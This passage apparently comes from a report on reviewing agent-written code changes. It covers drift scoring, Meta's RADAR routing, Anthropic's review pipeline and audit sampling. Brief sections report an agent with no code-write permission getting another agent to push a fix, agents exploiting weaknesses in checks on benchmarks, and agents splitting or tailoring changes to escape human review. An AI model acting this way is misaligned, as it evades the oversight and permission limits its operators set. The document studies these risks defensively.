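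The new shared check lets in anyone from support or finance, which changes who can open each page.

| | Order page before | Order page after | Invoice page before | Invoice page after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Finance staff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent-written change set might let support staff open invoices and see customers' bank details, while its summary makes the change look like tidying. A reviewer may then skim the permissions file. The tests would still pass if they check only that the right people have access, and not that support staff are blocked.

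Comparing the summary with the code won't reveal the problem, because the summary matches the code. The reviewer has to ask a question the summary doesn't cover, such as who can now do something they couldn't before. A team could add that question to its description template for change sets that touch permissions.

### Whether explanations improve judgment

An experiment on much smaller pieces of code suggests that incomplete explanations do harm. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short Python functions, each with an assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result. Language models had written the assertions, not all of them correct. Some assertions had an explanation in English, which could be exact, incomplete, too strict or wrong.

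Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in their judgments of both. By the earlier formula, their acceptance lowered the odds of an error by only about 31%.

Explanations didn't improve accuracy overall, and even exact ones made no significant difference. Participants were right 54% of the time with incomplete explanations and 63% with none. That difference could be chance, but incomplete explanations led to significantly lower accuracy than exact ones. They also made participants more confident (4.25 out of 5) than having no explanation did (3.99).

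These explanations only restated the assertion in English. A description might help a reviewer more if it included something the code doesn't contain, such as why the team wanted the change.

Research on other AI tools suggests something similar. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarizes experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not it was right. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), participants followed an AI system's recommendations most often when they came with a moderate amount of explanation. The study didn't test whether explanations help people notice bad recommendations, so it can't show whether participants were right to follow them.

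The first of these papers also cites evidence that people are less prone to over-rely on an AI system if they have to work on the task before seeing its answer, although this takes more effort. Before opening the summary, a reviewer could similarly read the original request and note which parts of the system it should affect. In the shop example, they would expect changes only to the order page, so any mention of invoices would stand out.

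### A second model's account of the change

A team can also have a model describe the code without giving it the author's account. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system at Meta that does this. ARCTIC first uses the developer's conversation with the agent, the plan and the description, but not the code, to infer a list of what the developer wanted. In a separate step called backtranslation, a model that isn't given the description or the conversation lists what the code changes. A model then compares the two lists and gives a drift score from 0 to 100. The score rises if the code leaves part of the request undone or adds risky changes that nobody asked for.

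In the shop example, backtranslation might produce "support staff can open invoices", which the request doesn't mention. But it might produce "merges two permission checks", which is as uninformative as the agent's own summary.

The researchers tested the drift score on 118 diffs that people had sorted into five levels of drift. The system chose the same level for 64% of them and was usually close when it was wrong. It was weakest in the middle of the scale, and recognized only 36% of the diffs that people had put in the second-worst level.

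When Meta introduced the system, authors who saw the drift score reduced it by 5.76 points more between versions than authors who didn't. Authors chose whether to use the new interface, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The result also relies on the system's own score, which authors could lower without making the code better.

With ARCTIC's help, some authors could approve and merge their own work without a colleague reviewing it first. These self-reviewed diffs were reverted 0.33% of the time, compared with 0.17% for standard diffs, although Meta attributed no defects to the self-reviewed ones. Both rates are low and the two groups contain different kinds of changes, so this is weak evidence of harm. None of these results shows whether reviewers find more defects with ARCTIC than without it.

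### Notes from the author

Authors can also attach notes to particular lines to guide the reviewer through the change. According to the CM Crossroads article on the Cisco study, authors did this in about 15% of reviews, and reviewers found "barely any defects" in those. SmartBear considered two explanations. Authors may have noticed and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out.

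A low count of defects found in review could mean that the author fixed defects while writing notes for the reviewer, or that the notes distracted the reviewer. Suppose a change set starts with ten defects and the reviewer finds one. If the author had already fixed eight while writing the notes, one defect remains. If the author fixed none and the notes distracted the reviewer, nine remain.

SmartBear therefore examined 300 annotated reviews and settled on the first explanation. In many of them, reviewers disputed the notes or considered effects elsewhere in the code. That is good evidence that these reviewers were still thinking, but it doesn't show that the authors had fixed anything beforehand. Careful authors may just be more likely to write notes. The chart also shows defect density, which would be lower anyway if authors mostly annotated long change sets.

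Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment in which reviewers who saw an existing comment about one bug did not overlook other types of defects. This is some further evidence against steering, but it may not apply to an author's note, which is more likely to reassure reviewers than to make them suspicious as a comment about a bug would.

If SmartBear's explanation is right, the benefit comes from the author rechecking the code, not from the notes. An agent can write fluent notes without rechecking the code. A team could count the faults its agent fixes when asked to annotate a change set, then compare how many planted defects reviewers find with and without the notes.

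### Reading order

An author can also suggest which files to read first, but Pirouzkhah and colleagues found such guidance in only 6.1% of descriptions. Most tools list files alphabetically. In a survey that Rahman and colleagues summarize in *Does Order Matter?*, only about a tenth of developers considered this the best order. They also cite a study in which 44.6% of reviewers departed from alphabetical order, often to start with large diffs, files connected to the description, or tests.

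Reordering files helps only if the new order is based on good information about where the defects are. In the earlier experiment on file position, reviewers found the discount defect 61% of the time when its file came first and 36% when it came last. Suppose those rates apply to two files, one of which contains a defect. If the defect is equally likely to be in either file, the reviewer has a 48.5% chance of finding it in either order. If there is an 80% chance that it is in the riskier file, putting that file first gives a 56% chance of finding it and putting it last gives 41%.

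It is hard to predict which parts of a diff most need a reviewer's attention. ARCTIC includes a tool called Spotlight that is meant to flag these few regions. Maddila and colleagues tested it on 208 diffs in which human reviewers had found a real problem. One of Spotlight's top five findings matched the problem's location in 9.8% of the diffs, compared with 3.0% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. A reviewer who read only the highlighted regions would usually miss the known problem.

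Reading the tests first may be safer. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which reviewers who did so found more defects in the tests and the same share of defects in the production code. This order could help in reviewing agent-written changes, where faulty tests may hide faulty code.

### Checklists

In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) tested two versions of a code review checklist on professional Java developers at an outsourcing company in India. One group reviewed without guidance, and another had an 18-item checklist beside the code. A third had a guided version of it that took them through the code one class and method at a time, highlighted the relevant lines and made them mark each item before moving on.

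| Share of defects found | No guidance (29 people) | Checklist (23) | Guided checklist (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31-line change set | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| 233-line change set | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| 490-line change set | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| All three | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Average total time | 51 minutes | 52 minutes | 82 minutes |

The overall differences could easily be due to chance. The guided version seemed to help with the smallest change set, but that effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for stress, hours worked and time spent. The conditions favored the checklists, because each defect had at least one relevant checklist item.

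The change sets came from the experiment by Baum and colleagues, whose participants found 59% of the defects in the small change set and 35% in the large ones. In the present experiment, 72% of participants had little or no review experience, and 39 of the 67 had already worked more than eight hours that day. These differences in experience and hours worked probably mattered far more than the checklist. Because every group found so few defects, the experiment provides little evidence about how a checklist affects experienced reviewers.

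### Test output

Test output is useful if the reviewer can see which tests ran, on which version of the code, and what they would catch. In Rahman and colleagues' survey on AI pull requests, 65% of respondents said they run or inspect tests when checking complicated logic written by an AI system, compared with 52% when a human wrote it. But only 24% considered tests of the risky behavior enough to approve an AI pull request, compared with 41% for a human one. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

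If the agent also wrote the tests, a reviewer can check them by breaking the code on purpose. In an online shop's code, for example, they can delete the line that rejects expired discount codes and run the tests again. If the tests still pass, they don't show that the shop rejects expired codes. This check takes a few minutes and doesn't rely on the agent's account of what the tests cover.

### Reviewing the plan instead of the code

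Some companies propose that people review what the code is meant to do while machines review most of the code. In Anthropic's 2026 development playbook, a team keeps a specification of what the software must do and a plan for building it alongside the code. Every pull request gets three automated checks, for bugs, security problems and compliance with the specification, the plan and the team's design principles. People judge whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. The automated findings don't approve or block a change by themselves, and a person responsible for that part of the code still has to approve it.

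The playbook gives the example of a page that shows customers the status of their insurance claims. The agent's code requests the status from an older system every time the page redraws. According to the plan, the page should cache the status, because the older system can handle only 50 requests a second. A reviewer who saw only the diff would have no reason to object.

At Salesforce, pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines, but the time reviewers spent on the largest ones stopped growing or fell. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, describes the company's response, a tool called Prizm. It works out the purpose of a change from the code, the assigned task, earlier pull requests and past defects. It then groups related edits from different files and adds the groups and a summary to the pull request description.

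Inferring a change's purpose partly from its code is risky. If the code mistakenly lets support staff open invoices, the tool may describe that access as intended. ARCTIC avoids this by inferring intent without the code, and Anthropic's method does so by using a plan written beforehand. Neither Anthropic nor Salesforce reports how its approach affects the detection rate.

The main argument for reviewing plans is that they are short. Suppose that of 100 defective change sets, 30 follow a faulty plan and 70 are faulty implementations of a sound one. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each plan and recognizes 80% of the faulty ones stops 24 of the 100. By the earlier estimate, spending the same 20 minutes on 4,000 lines of code would stop about one. The numbers are invented, but reading the plan is the better use of the time. It also lets the reviewer object before the agent has written any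 code.

But a correct plan doesn't guarantee correct code. A reviewer who caught every faulty plan would still leave the other 70 defective change sets to tests and automated checks. Plans also omit cases. "Add an expiry date to discount codes and reject expired ones" is a sound plan, but it doesn't cover the 5,000 existing codes without a date, which the shop in the earlier example rejected. A plan that covered every such case might be nearly as long as the code.

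People may not be good at judging specifications either. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers accepted about half of the incorrect assertions, which were tiny specifications. Automated comparison also makes errors. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models systematically overcorrect when they judge whether code meets its requirements, so someone has to check their objections.

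### A summary that a reviewer can test

A summary is more useful if the reviewer can check it without trusting its author. For the order search, the agent could have submitted a list of claims, each with the lines it refers to and the evidence for it.

| Claim | Where | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff can search for orders by discount code | Order search, lines 40–78 | A new test fails on the old code and passes on the new |
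| The order and invoice pages share one permission check | Permissions, lines 12–19 | The existing permission tests pass |
| Finance staff can now open the order page | Permissions, line 15 | None |
| Support staff can now open invoices | Permissions, line 16 | None |

Below the table, the agent would list what it did not check, such as how fast the search runs on the shop's full order history, and any deviations from the request, which here include both changes in access. The reviewer should compare the listed deviations with the developer's original words, because an agent that misunderstood the request will also paraphrase it wrongly. The evidence should link to results from the project's own test system, since an agent can write "all tests pass" without running the tests.

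The summary should also explain why the agent chose its approach. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) notes that assistants often explain what their code does but not why it suits the project, which alternatives they considered or what the trade-offs were. If the agent had written that it merged the two checks to avoid repeating code, the reviewer could have replied that the repetition was deliberate.

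A reviewer short of time can check a few claims at random. If two of ten claims are false, checking three gives a 53% chance of finding at least one, and a single false claim is a good reason to check the rest. But random checks can't reveal a change that the agent left out of the list. A tool could help with this by listing every changed line that no claim refers to, so that the reviewer can read those lines first. The team would have to reject claims like "reorganizes permissions, lines 1–400", because one such claim would cover every line in the file.

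## Choosing which changes a person must read

Even a summary that is easy to check takes time, and a team that receives more work than it can read will leave some unread. Without a rule, what goes unread depends on who is busy and which files are listed last alphabetically. The team can instead decide beforehand which change sets a person must read and which can merge after automated checks alone.

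### Dividing a fixed number of hours

Suppose a team has *H* hours for reading. Change set *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of being defective and would cost *c*ᵢ if the defect got through. After *t*ᵢ hours of reading, the reviewer has a chance *D*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ) of finding it. The expected loss is

Σ *p*ᵢ·*c*ᵢ·(1 − *D*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ)),

where the reading times add up to *H*. The loss is smallest if each extra half-hour goes to the change set where it raises *p*·*c*·*D* the most. A change set that is probably defective may therefore deserve no reading, either because the defect would do little harm or because reading wouldn't reveal it, as with a generated file.

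Say the online shop has ten change sets and five hours to read them. Two affect payments, and each has a 20% chance of a defect that would take 100 hours to fix. The other eight affect help pages, and each has a 5% chance of a defect that would take 10 hours to fix. A reviewer finds 30% of the remaining defects in each half-hour of reading, and so finds 83% in two and a half hours.

| | Equal time for all ten | All time on the two payment changes |
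|---|---|---|
| Reading per payment change | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Reading per help-page change | 30 minutes | None |
| Expected loss prevented, payments | 12 hours | 33.3 hours |
| Expected loss prevented, help pages | 1.2 hours | None |
| Expected loss remaining, of 44 hours | 30.8 hours | 10.7 hours |

Concentrating review time prevents about two and a half times as much loss as spreading it out. Even the fifth half-hour on a payment change saves an average of 86 minutes of repairs. The first half-hour on a help page saves only 9 minutes, less than the review takes, so the team would be better off not reading the help pages even if it had time to spare.

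This depends on knowing which change sets are risky. If the team mistakes one payment change for a help page and one help page for a payment change, it prevents about 17 hours of loss, still more than the 13.2 hours it would prevent by reading all the change sets equally. If it mistakes both payment changes for help pages, it prevents less than one hour. A mediocre ranking can prevent more loss than no ranking, but not if its mistakes mainly involve the most harmful changes.

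### How RADAR sorts diffs at Meta

Adams and colleagues describe Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a working system that selects which diffs can land without a person reading them and sends the rest to human reviewers.

RADAR first checks where a diff came from. Some diffs come from deterministic codemods, programs that make the same specified edit in many places, such as replacing an outdated function call. Engineers approve the codemod once, and its diffs then skip both the risk score and the language-model review. If a language model generates the edits, RADAR assesses each diff individually because the results can vary. It does the same for diffs from Meta's RACER agent, which works from runbooks, stored prompts that each cover one type of task, such as removing unused code.

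RADAR then applies eligibility rules. Over the past 60 days, a runbook must have had no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of landed diffs. RADAR can therefore block one runbook and accept another that makes identical edits. Meta also caps each runbook at 10 to 2,000 diffs a day, depending on its record, and permanently blocks some that have caused incidents or target sensitive areas. A diff written by a person qualifies only if its author has a suitable role or recent experience and belongs to a team with an on-call rotation. RADAR leaves open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting controls to human reviewers, whoever wrote the change.

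A machine-learning model then gives the diff a risk score, which estimates how likely the diff is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Meta expresses its limits on this score as percentiles. P5 admits the 5% of diffs with the lowest scores, and P50 admits the lowest-scoring half.

| Source of the diff | Usual risk limit | Does a language model review each diff? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | None | No |
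| AI-generated codemod | P20 | Yes |
| RACER runbook on the approved list | P50 | Yes |
| Any other RACER runbook | P20 | Yes |
| Person | P5 | Yes |

Organizations within Meta can set their own limits. One organization has relaxed its limit for automated diffs so far that the score effectively has no influence, and the organization relies on the language model instead.

That model reads the code and sorts each edit into categories. Safe ones include formatting, extra logging, new tests and restructuring that doesn't alter behavior. A diff can skip human review only if the model places every edit in a safe category and reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk, such as a logic error, a security hole or a large structural change, sends the diff to a person.

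RADAR also requires deterministic checks, which follow fixed rules. For human-written diffs, these include automated builds and tests. An approved automated diff waits for a set period before it lands, and a person can still reject it during that time. A human author whose diff passes can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the diff also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it.

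### What Meta's results show

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. The diffs it reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other diffs and one-fiftieth the production incident rate. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

The difference in incidents doesn't show that machine review is safer than human review, because RADAR selects diffs that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 50 of 10,000 diffs would cause an incident. The 1,000 flagged diffs would include 30 of them, and the other 9,000 would include 20. The incident rate would be 3% for the flagged diffs and 0.22% for the rest, a more than thirteenfold difference even if people reviewed both groups the same way. RADAR's usual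 limits are stricter than in this example, and the language model then removes more of the risky diffs. Selection could therefore account for most, and perhaps all, of the difference in incidents.

The published rates may also make RADAR look safer than it is, because they cover every diff it reviewed, including the 38% it didn't land. People may have landed many of these later, but any that never landed could not have caused an incident or needed a revert. If none of them landed, the revert rate per landed diff would be about 1.6 times the published rate.

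Meta also relaxed a risk limit from P25 to P50, and Adams and colleagues report that this didn't reduce safety. But they give revert and incident rates only for all 535,290 diffs combined, not separately for before and after the change, so problems among the newly admitted diffs might not show up. To find out whether human review adds anything, Meta would have to assign eligible diffs at random to human or machine review.

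The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a diff to closing it by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. The reduction was about 77% if human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer than RADAR's, or about 70% if they took 3.3 times as long.

### How the Claude Code team decides

The Claude Code team at Anthropic uses a version of this arrangement, which Wang described in October 2026. Claude first runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without having seen the work that led to it. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs, others vote on each finding, and a separate review looks for security problems. Unresolved findings block the merge. A classifier then estimates the risk and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve the change.

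A person must always review changes to some parts of the code, whatever the classifier's estimate, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. These parts include billing, the program that installs updates and the files that control automated testing, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post about the process.

The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author. It tracks how long each pull request waits for a person and how many human approvals and comments it gets. It also uses reverts and incidents as a check. Wang argues that if they rise, the team has only moved human work from reviewing code to repairing it.

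The exemptions grew gradually. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), team member Cat Wu said that people reviewed everything at first. The team stopped requiring human review of certain files once the automated reviewer caught all the issues in them. By July, after more than six months, Claude alone reviewed many changes to the "outer layers" of the product, while designated owners still read every critical change to the core. When a pull request causes an incident, the team adds that pull request to a test set, on which later versions of the reviewer must do at least as well as earlier ones.

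Catching all the issues in a file must mean catching all the issues the team knew about. If people and the automated reviewer had both missed a defect, the automated reviewer would still have scored 100%. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the automated reviewer can replace the existing human review than that either is good.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may still have risen. For example, going from 5% of 1,000 pull requests to 3% of 2,000 would increase reverts from 50 to 60. But if the risk classifier had been letting in many obvious faults, the share of pull requests reverted should have risen.

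The reason the reverted share fell is less clear. Anthropic's models improved during 2026, so the drafts may have gotten better regardless of review, and there was no comparison group. The team can also turn off a faulty feature with a flag (a switch in the code) or repair it with another change. Neither counts as a revert, so using them more often would lower the reverted share without improving the code.

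### Criticism of the process

Anthropic sells tools for this kind of review. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced an automated reviewer in March 2026 and described approval as "still a human call". In November, the company launched a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*). Its account of how well its own developers manage with less human review therefore also promotes its products. The figures may be accurate, but the company had a reason to choose favorable ones and has not released the data behind them.

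The most specific outside criticism comes from paddo, who praises the process but objects that every reviewer in it is Claude. Copies of one model may share a blind spot, so their votes aren't independent. In paddo's own work, models from other companies did 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and found at least one serious bug in 29 of them. The bugs included a refund that the system counted twice and a way for one user to read another's files.

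These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some bugs entered the code after Claude's review, so Claude hadn't missed them. Claude also judged which findings were real. The logs don't measure how often Anthropic's more elaborate process would miss such bugs, but they are evidence that a change can pass Claude's review with serious faults that another model can find.

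In *Beyond Code Generation*, a synthesis of research on coding agents, Bhati (2026) raises the same concern about one model approving another's work and asks what independent evidence remains. Bhati suggests varying the checks with the risk instead of concluding that people should read every line. A risky change might need separate security checks, tests written by people, approval from the code's owner and a trial release to a few users, while a documentation change would need much less.

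In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, estimates that the automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, since those bugs got through whatever checks existed at the time, but the reviews would still have missed about two thirds. The share caught may also be lower for new kinds of bugs, because Anthropic uses past incidents to improve its reviewers.

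### Risky changes that score as safe

In the example of 10,000 diffs, 50 would cause incidents, and the 1,000 flagged diffs include 30 of them. If people read only the flagged diffs and detect 60% of the harmful ones there, they catch 18. If they spread the same hours over all 10,000 diffs instead, they would need to detect 36% of the harmful ones to do as well, with a tenth of the time for each diff. Reading only the flagged diffs is probably the better choice here, but nobody reads the other 20 harmful diffs, so human review can catch at most 30.

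Flagging risky diffs may also help reviewers. Harmful diffs make up 3% of the flagged group, compared with 0.5% of all diffs, and this higher rate should weaken the low-prevalence effect. Reviewers who know a diff was flagged as risky also have a reason to look closely.

The worst errors are likely to be in changes that look routine. In the earlier example, an agent merged two permission checks, which let support staff open invoices. A model could easily classify that change as restructuring that doesn't alter behavior, a category RADAR treats as safe. A risk model trained on past incidents may also be poor at detecting a type of failure that has never happened at the company.

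Requiring a person to read every change to certain files protects against some of these errors, because the rule doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the risk. A rule for the permissions folder would have sent that change to a person. But a file's location is also an imperfect guide to risk. If the shop's billing code uses a general rounding function from another folder, an agent could alter every customer's bill by changing that function, without touching a billing file. To catch this, the team would have to extend the rule to everything billing depends on, which in a large system might be most of the code.

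### Harm that reverts and incidents don't record

Both companies judge their exemptions by reverts and incidents, which mostly reflect harm that someone notices quickly and can trace to a change. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that teams can fix a fault without recording an incident, that some reverts are only precautions, and that the cause can be hard to identify when several changes land close together. This last problem will occur more often as a team merges more changes each day.

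Slow harm is easier to miss. If a thousand exempt changes each add a function that already exists elsewhere in the code, none will cause an incident, but later changes will take longer and developers will fix some bugs in only one copy. A leak of customer data can also go unnoticed for months. If one is discovered after 90 days, a decision based on the runbook's last 60 days will not have taken it into account, and thousands of the runbook's diffs may have landed in the meantime.

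A team could partly correct for this by rechecking its exempt changes after six months or a year. It could look at how often developers had to rewrite them, how much duplicated code they contain and whether they contributed to later bugs. The recheck would come too late to stop a harmful runbook, but it could show that the guardrails were failing to catch some problems.

### Agents and the changes that get through

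Developers and agents may also tailor their changes to qualify for an exemption. If a runbook's diffs keep going to human reviewers, its developer may revise the prompt until the diffs are exempt. The revised prompt may produce safer code, or code that merely avoids whatever the checks flag. An agent could also split a risky change into parts that each score as safe, which is awkward because splitting changes is otherwise good practice.

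Repeated attempts can get a defect past a reviewer even if nobody intends it. Suppose an automated reviewer wrongly passes a defective change set 5% of the time, and the agent makes small revisions after each refusal without fixing the defect. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that the change set passes within *k* rounds is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 14% for three rounds, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. The true figures should be lower, because real verdicts on similar code won't be fully independent and an agent that gets useful comments will often fix the defect.

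InfoQ and paddo both report that one of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The automated reviewer now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to rethink the change. According to paddo, who has no such limit, some of the bugs found in late rounds may have come from earlier fixes.

There is some evidence that agents exploit weaknesses in the checks on their work. Bhati cites SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming tasks, in which researchers observed this behavior in 13.8% of attempts. A benchmark with a fixed goal may encourage such behavior more than ordinary work does, so we can't assume the same rate for a company's pull requests.

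Clinton describes an incident-investigation agent at Anthropic that could read logs and write documents but had no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, the agent asked another Claude agent to push a fix, on its own initiative. A required human review caught this. Clinton concludes that limits on an agent must cover the other agents it can reach. The same applies to routing changes for review, because an agent that can't get its own change exempted may be able to ask another agent that can.

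### Less shared knowledge of the code

Exempting changes from human review also weakens a team's shared understanding of its code. Osmani, who co-wrote the Claude Code team's post, writes that teams used to learn how a system fit together as a side effect of reading each other's diffs. If most diffs merge unread, teams lose this way of learning, and the revert rate may not show the effect for a long time.

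The loss can eventually weaken the reviews that people still do. Someone judging a difficult payment change may have learned the payment system by reading fifty easy ones. A new developer who sees only the changes that a classifier flags as dangerous would start with the hardest material. The allocation model above omits this effect because it counts only the defects that reading finds now. Including it would raise the value of reading some safe change sets, especially for people who are new to that part of the code.

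Adams and colleagues write that a network analysis found the trade-off favorable for now, because RADAR's diffs differ from those people usually review. They add that this may change as RADAR handles more diffs. The paper doesn't present the analysis, so readers can't judge how much knowledge Meta's engineers have lost.

### Auditing a random sample

A team can check its exemptions by having people thoroughly review a random sample of exempt change sets. Unlike a revert rate, this can reveal defects that nobody has noticed yet. The team must know each exempt change set's chance of selection, and agents must not be able to predict which ones people will read.

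Suppose reviewers audit 300 exempt change sets and find no defects. If 1% of all the exempt ones were defective, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. In general, if the auditors detect a share *D* of defects and find none in *n* change sets, the upper limit is roughly

3 / (*n*·*D*).

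The table assumes 20 minutes per change set, enough for 100 lines at 300 lines an hour.

| Change sets audited, no defects found | Reading time | Upper limit if auditors detect every defect | Upper limit if they detect half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 hours | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 100 hours | 1% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 333 hours | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 hours | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The number of exempt change sets hardly affects these limits, so a large company needs no larger an audit than a small one. But a limit of 1% can still allow a great deal of harm. Among the 331,720 diffs that RADAR landed, it would allow more than 3,300 defective ones.

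Auditors will miss some defects. The low-prevalence problem is also extreme for them, because the checks have already removed most of the bad changes and an auditor may read hundreds of sound ones in a row. Planting defects in the sample would help with this and provide an estimate of *D*. If an auditor finds half of the planted defects and no real ones in 300 change sets, this shows only that the real defect rate is below about 2%, assuming real defects are as easy to find as planted ones.

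Anthropic uses several of these methods. According to Clinton, the company logs every automated approval with the reasons for it, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. New automated reviewers at first only post comments for people to approve, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past them. Clinton doesn't report how large the sample is or how many defects people have found in it.

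Auditors find more defects per hour if they weight the sample by risk, but they then have to correct for the weighting when they estimate the overall defect rate. If they audit 10% of the medium-risk changes and 1% of the low-risk ones, each defect they find represents about 10 in the medium-risk group and about 100 in the low-risk group. The weighting also relies on the same kind of estimate that the audit is meant to test, so a dangerous change that was scored as safe is among the least likely to be audited. Auditors should therefore choose part of the sample without using the score.

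The same arithmetic applies to the 60-day record that Meta requires of each runbook. If a runbook has landed 300 diffs without an incident, its true incident rate could still be almost 1%. At the highest cap of 2,000 diffs a day, that rate would cause nearly 20 incidents daily. Meta can pause a runbook as soon as incidents appear, and it raises the caps only for runbooks with good records, so the damage should stay small if the harm is visible. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% in advance would take about 3,000 diffs without an incident.

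A team with enough volume could also have people review a random share of its exempt change sets before the merge, then compare later faults in the reviewed and unreviewed groups. RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 diffs a day, and at its approval rate of about 60%, about 15,000 of these would be exempt. Sending 1% of them to people would take about 50 hours of reading a day and produce 4,500 human-reviewed diffs a month. Incidents are so rare among such diffs that the comparison might need many months. The team would learn much sooner from the diffs reviewers reject, because each rejection is either a mistaken objection or a fault that RADAR was about to land.

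## Automated reviewers and the person who relies on them

An automated reviewer is the main check on change sets that nobody reads, and it has usually commented on the others before a person opens the diff. How well it protects the shared code depends on the share of defects it finds and, where a person still has to approve, on how its comments affect how that person reads the code.

### How a suspicion becomes a finding

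Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its automated reviewer, describes a typical current design. When a pull request opens, several agents examine the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, such as logic errors or security holes. A verification step checks each possible problem against how the code behaves and discards those that don't hold up. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts each one as a comment on the relevant line.

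Suppose an agent has changed the online shop's permission check and its discount code rules. One searching agent reports that expired codes may still work, and another reports that support staff may be able to open invoices. The verification step finds an earlier line that rejects expired codes, so it drops the first report. It then traces the permission check to the invoice page, finds nothing there to stop support staff, and keeps the second report, which goes to the top of the list.

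Verification reduces false alarms, but it can't find defects that the searching agents missed, and it may discard real ones. Suppose the agents find 70 of 100 defects and raise 70 false alarms. If verification discards 10% of the real defects and 95% of the false alarms, the list contains 63 real defects and three or four false alarms. The share of false alarms falls from half to about 5%, while the detection rate falls from 70% to 63%.

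By default, the product looks for bugs that would break a working system, not for poor formatting or missing tests. It always reports a neutral result on GitHub, so it doesn't block a merge unless the team adds a rule for that.

### False alarms and missed defects

When Anthropic launched the product in March 2026, it reported results from its own pull requests. Of those with more than 1,000 changed lines, 84% had findings, with an average of 7.5 findings per pull request. Of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, 31% had findings, with an average of 0.5. These averages must include pull requests without findings, because otherwise the average could not be below one. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect.

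That last figure measures false alarms but not missed defects, because engineers can only mark comments that the reviewer made. Suppose the reviewer reports 75 defects in ten large pull requests, all of them real, so engineers mark 0% of its findings as incorrect. It found 94% of the defects if those pull requests contained 80, but only 25% if they contained 300.

Even as a measure of false alarms, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many findings the engineers judged. The current product puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every comment, but someone who ignores a wrong comment may press neither. If engineers rated only a tenth of the findings, reported false alarms equal to 1% of all findings would be 10% of the rated ones.

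The announcement also describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a production service. The automated reviewer flagged it as critical, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it alone. This shows that the tool can find serious defects that people miss, though not how often it does.

### Why a reviewer may stay silent

OpenAI also reviews all its internal pull requests automatically. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that the company deliberately accepted more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a noisy tool. They want each comment to be worth more than it costs. If *p* is the chance that a finding is correct, *S* the cost it saves when it is, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the damage from a false alarm, the expected value of reporting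 it is

*p·S* − *V* − (1 − *p*)·*F*.

This is positive when *p* exceeds (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*). Suppose checking a finding takes 15 minutes and the patience lost to a false alarm is equivalent to another 30. A bug that would take five hours to repair is then worth reporting if it has a 14% chance of being real, but one that would take 20 minutes needs a 90% chance. A review without comments therefore means that nothing met the tool's threshold for reporting, though the tool may still have found something suspicious.

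Authors change the code after 52.7% of the comments that OpenAI's reviewer leaves, but the other comments weren't necessarily wrong. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even experienced engineers find it hard to judge comments on code they don't maintain. Trębacz also described initially dismissing a comment on familiar code, then finding after an hour's work that it was right. A change doesn't prove that a comment was right either, since authors often have Codex make the change and may not have thought much about the problem themselves.

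### Tests with known bugs

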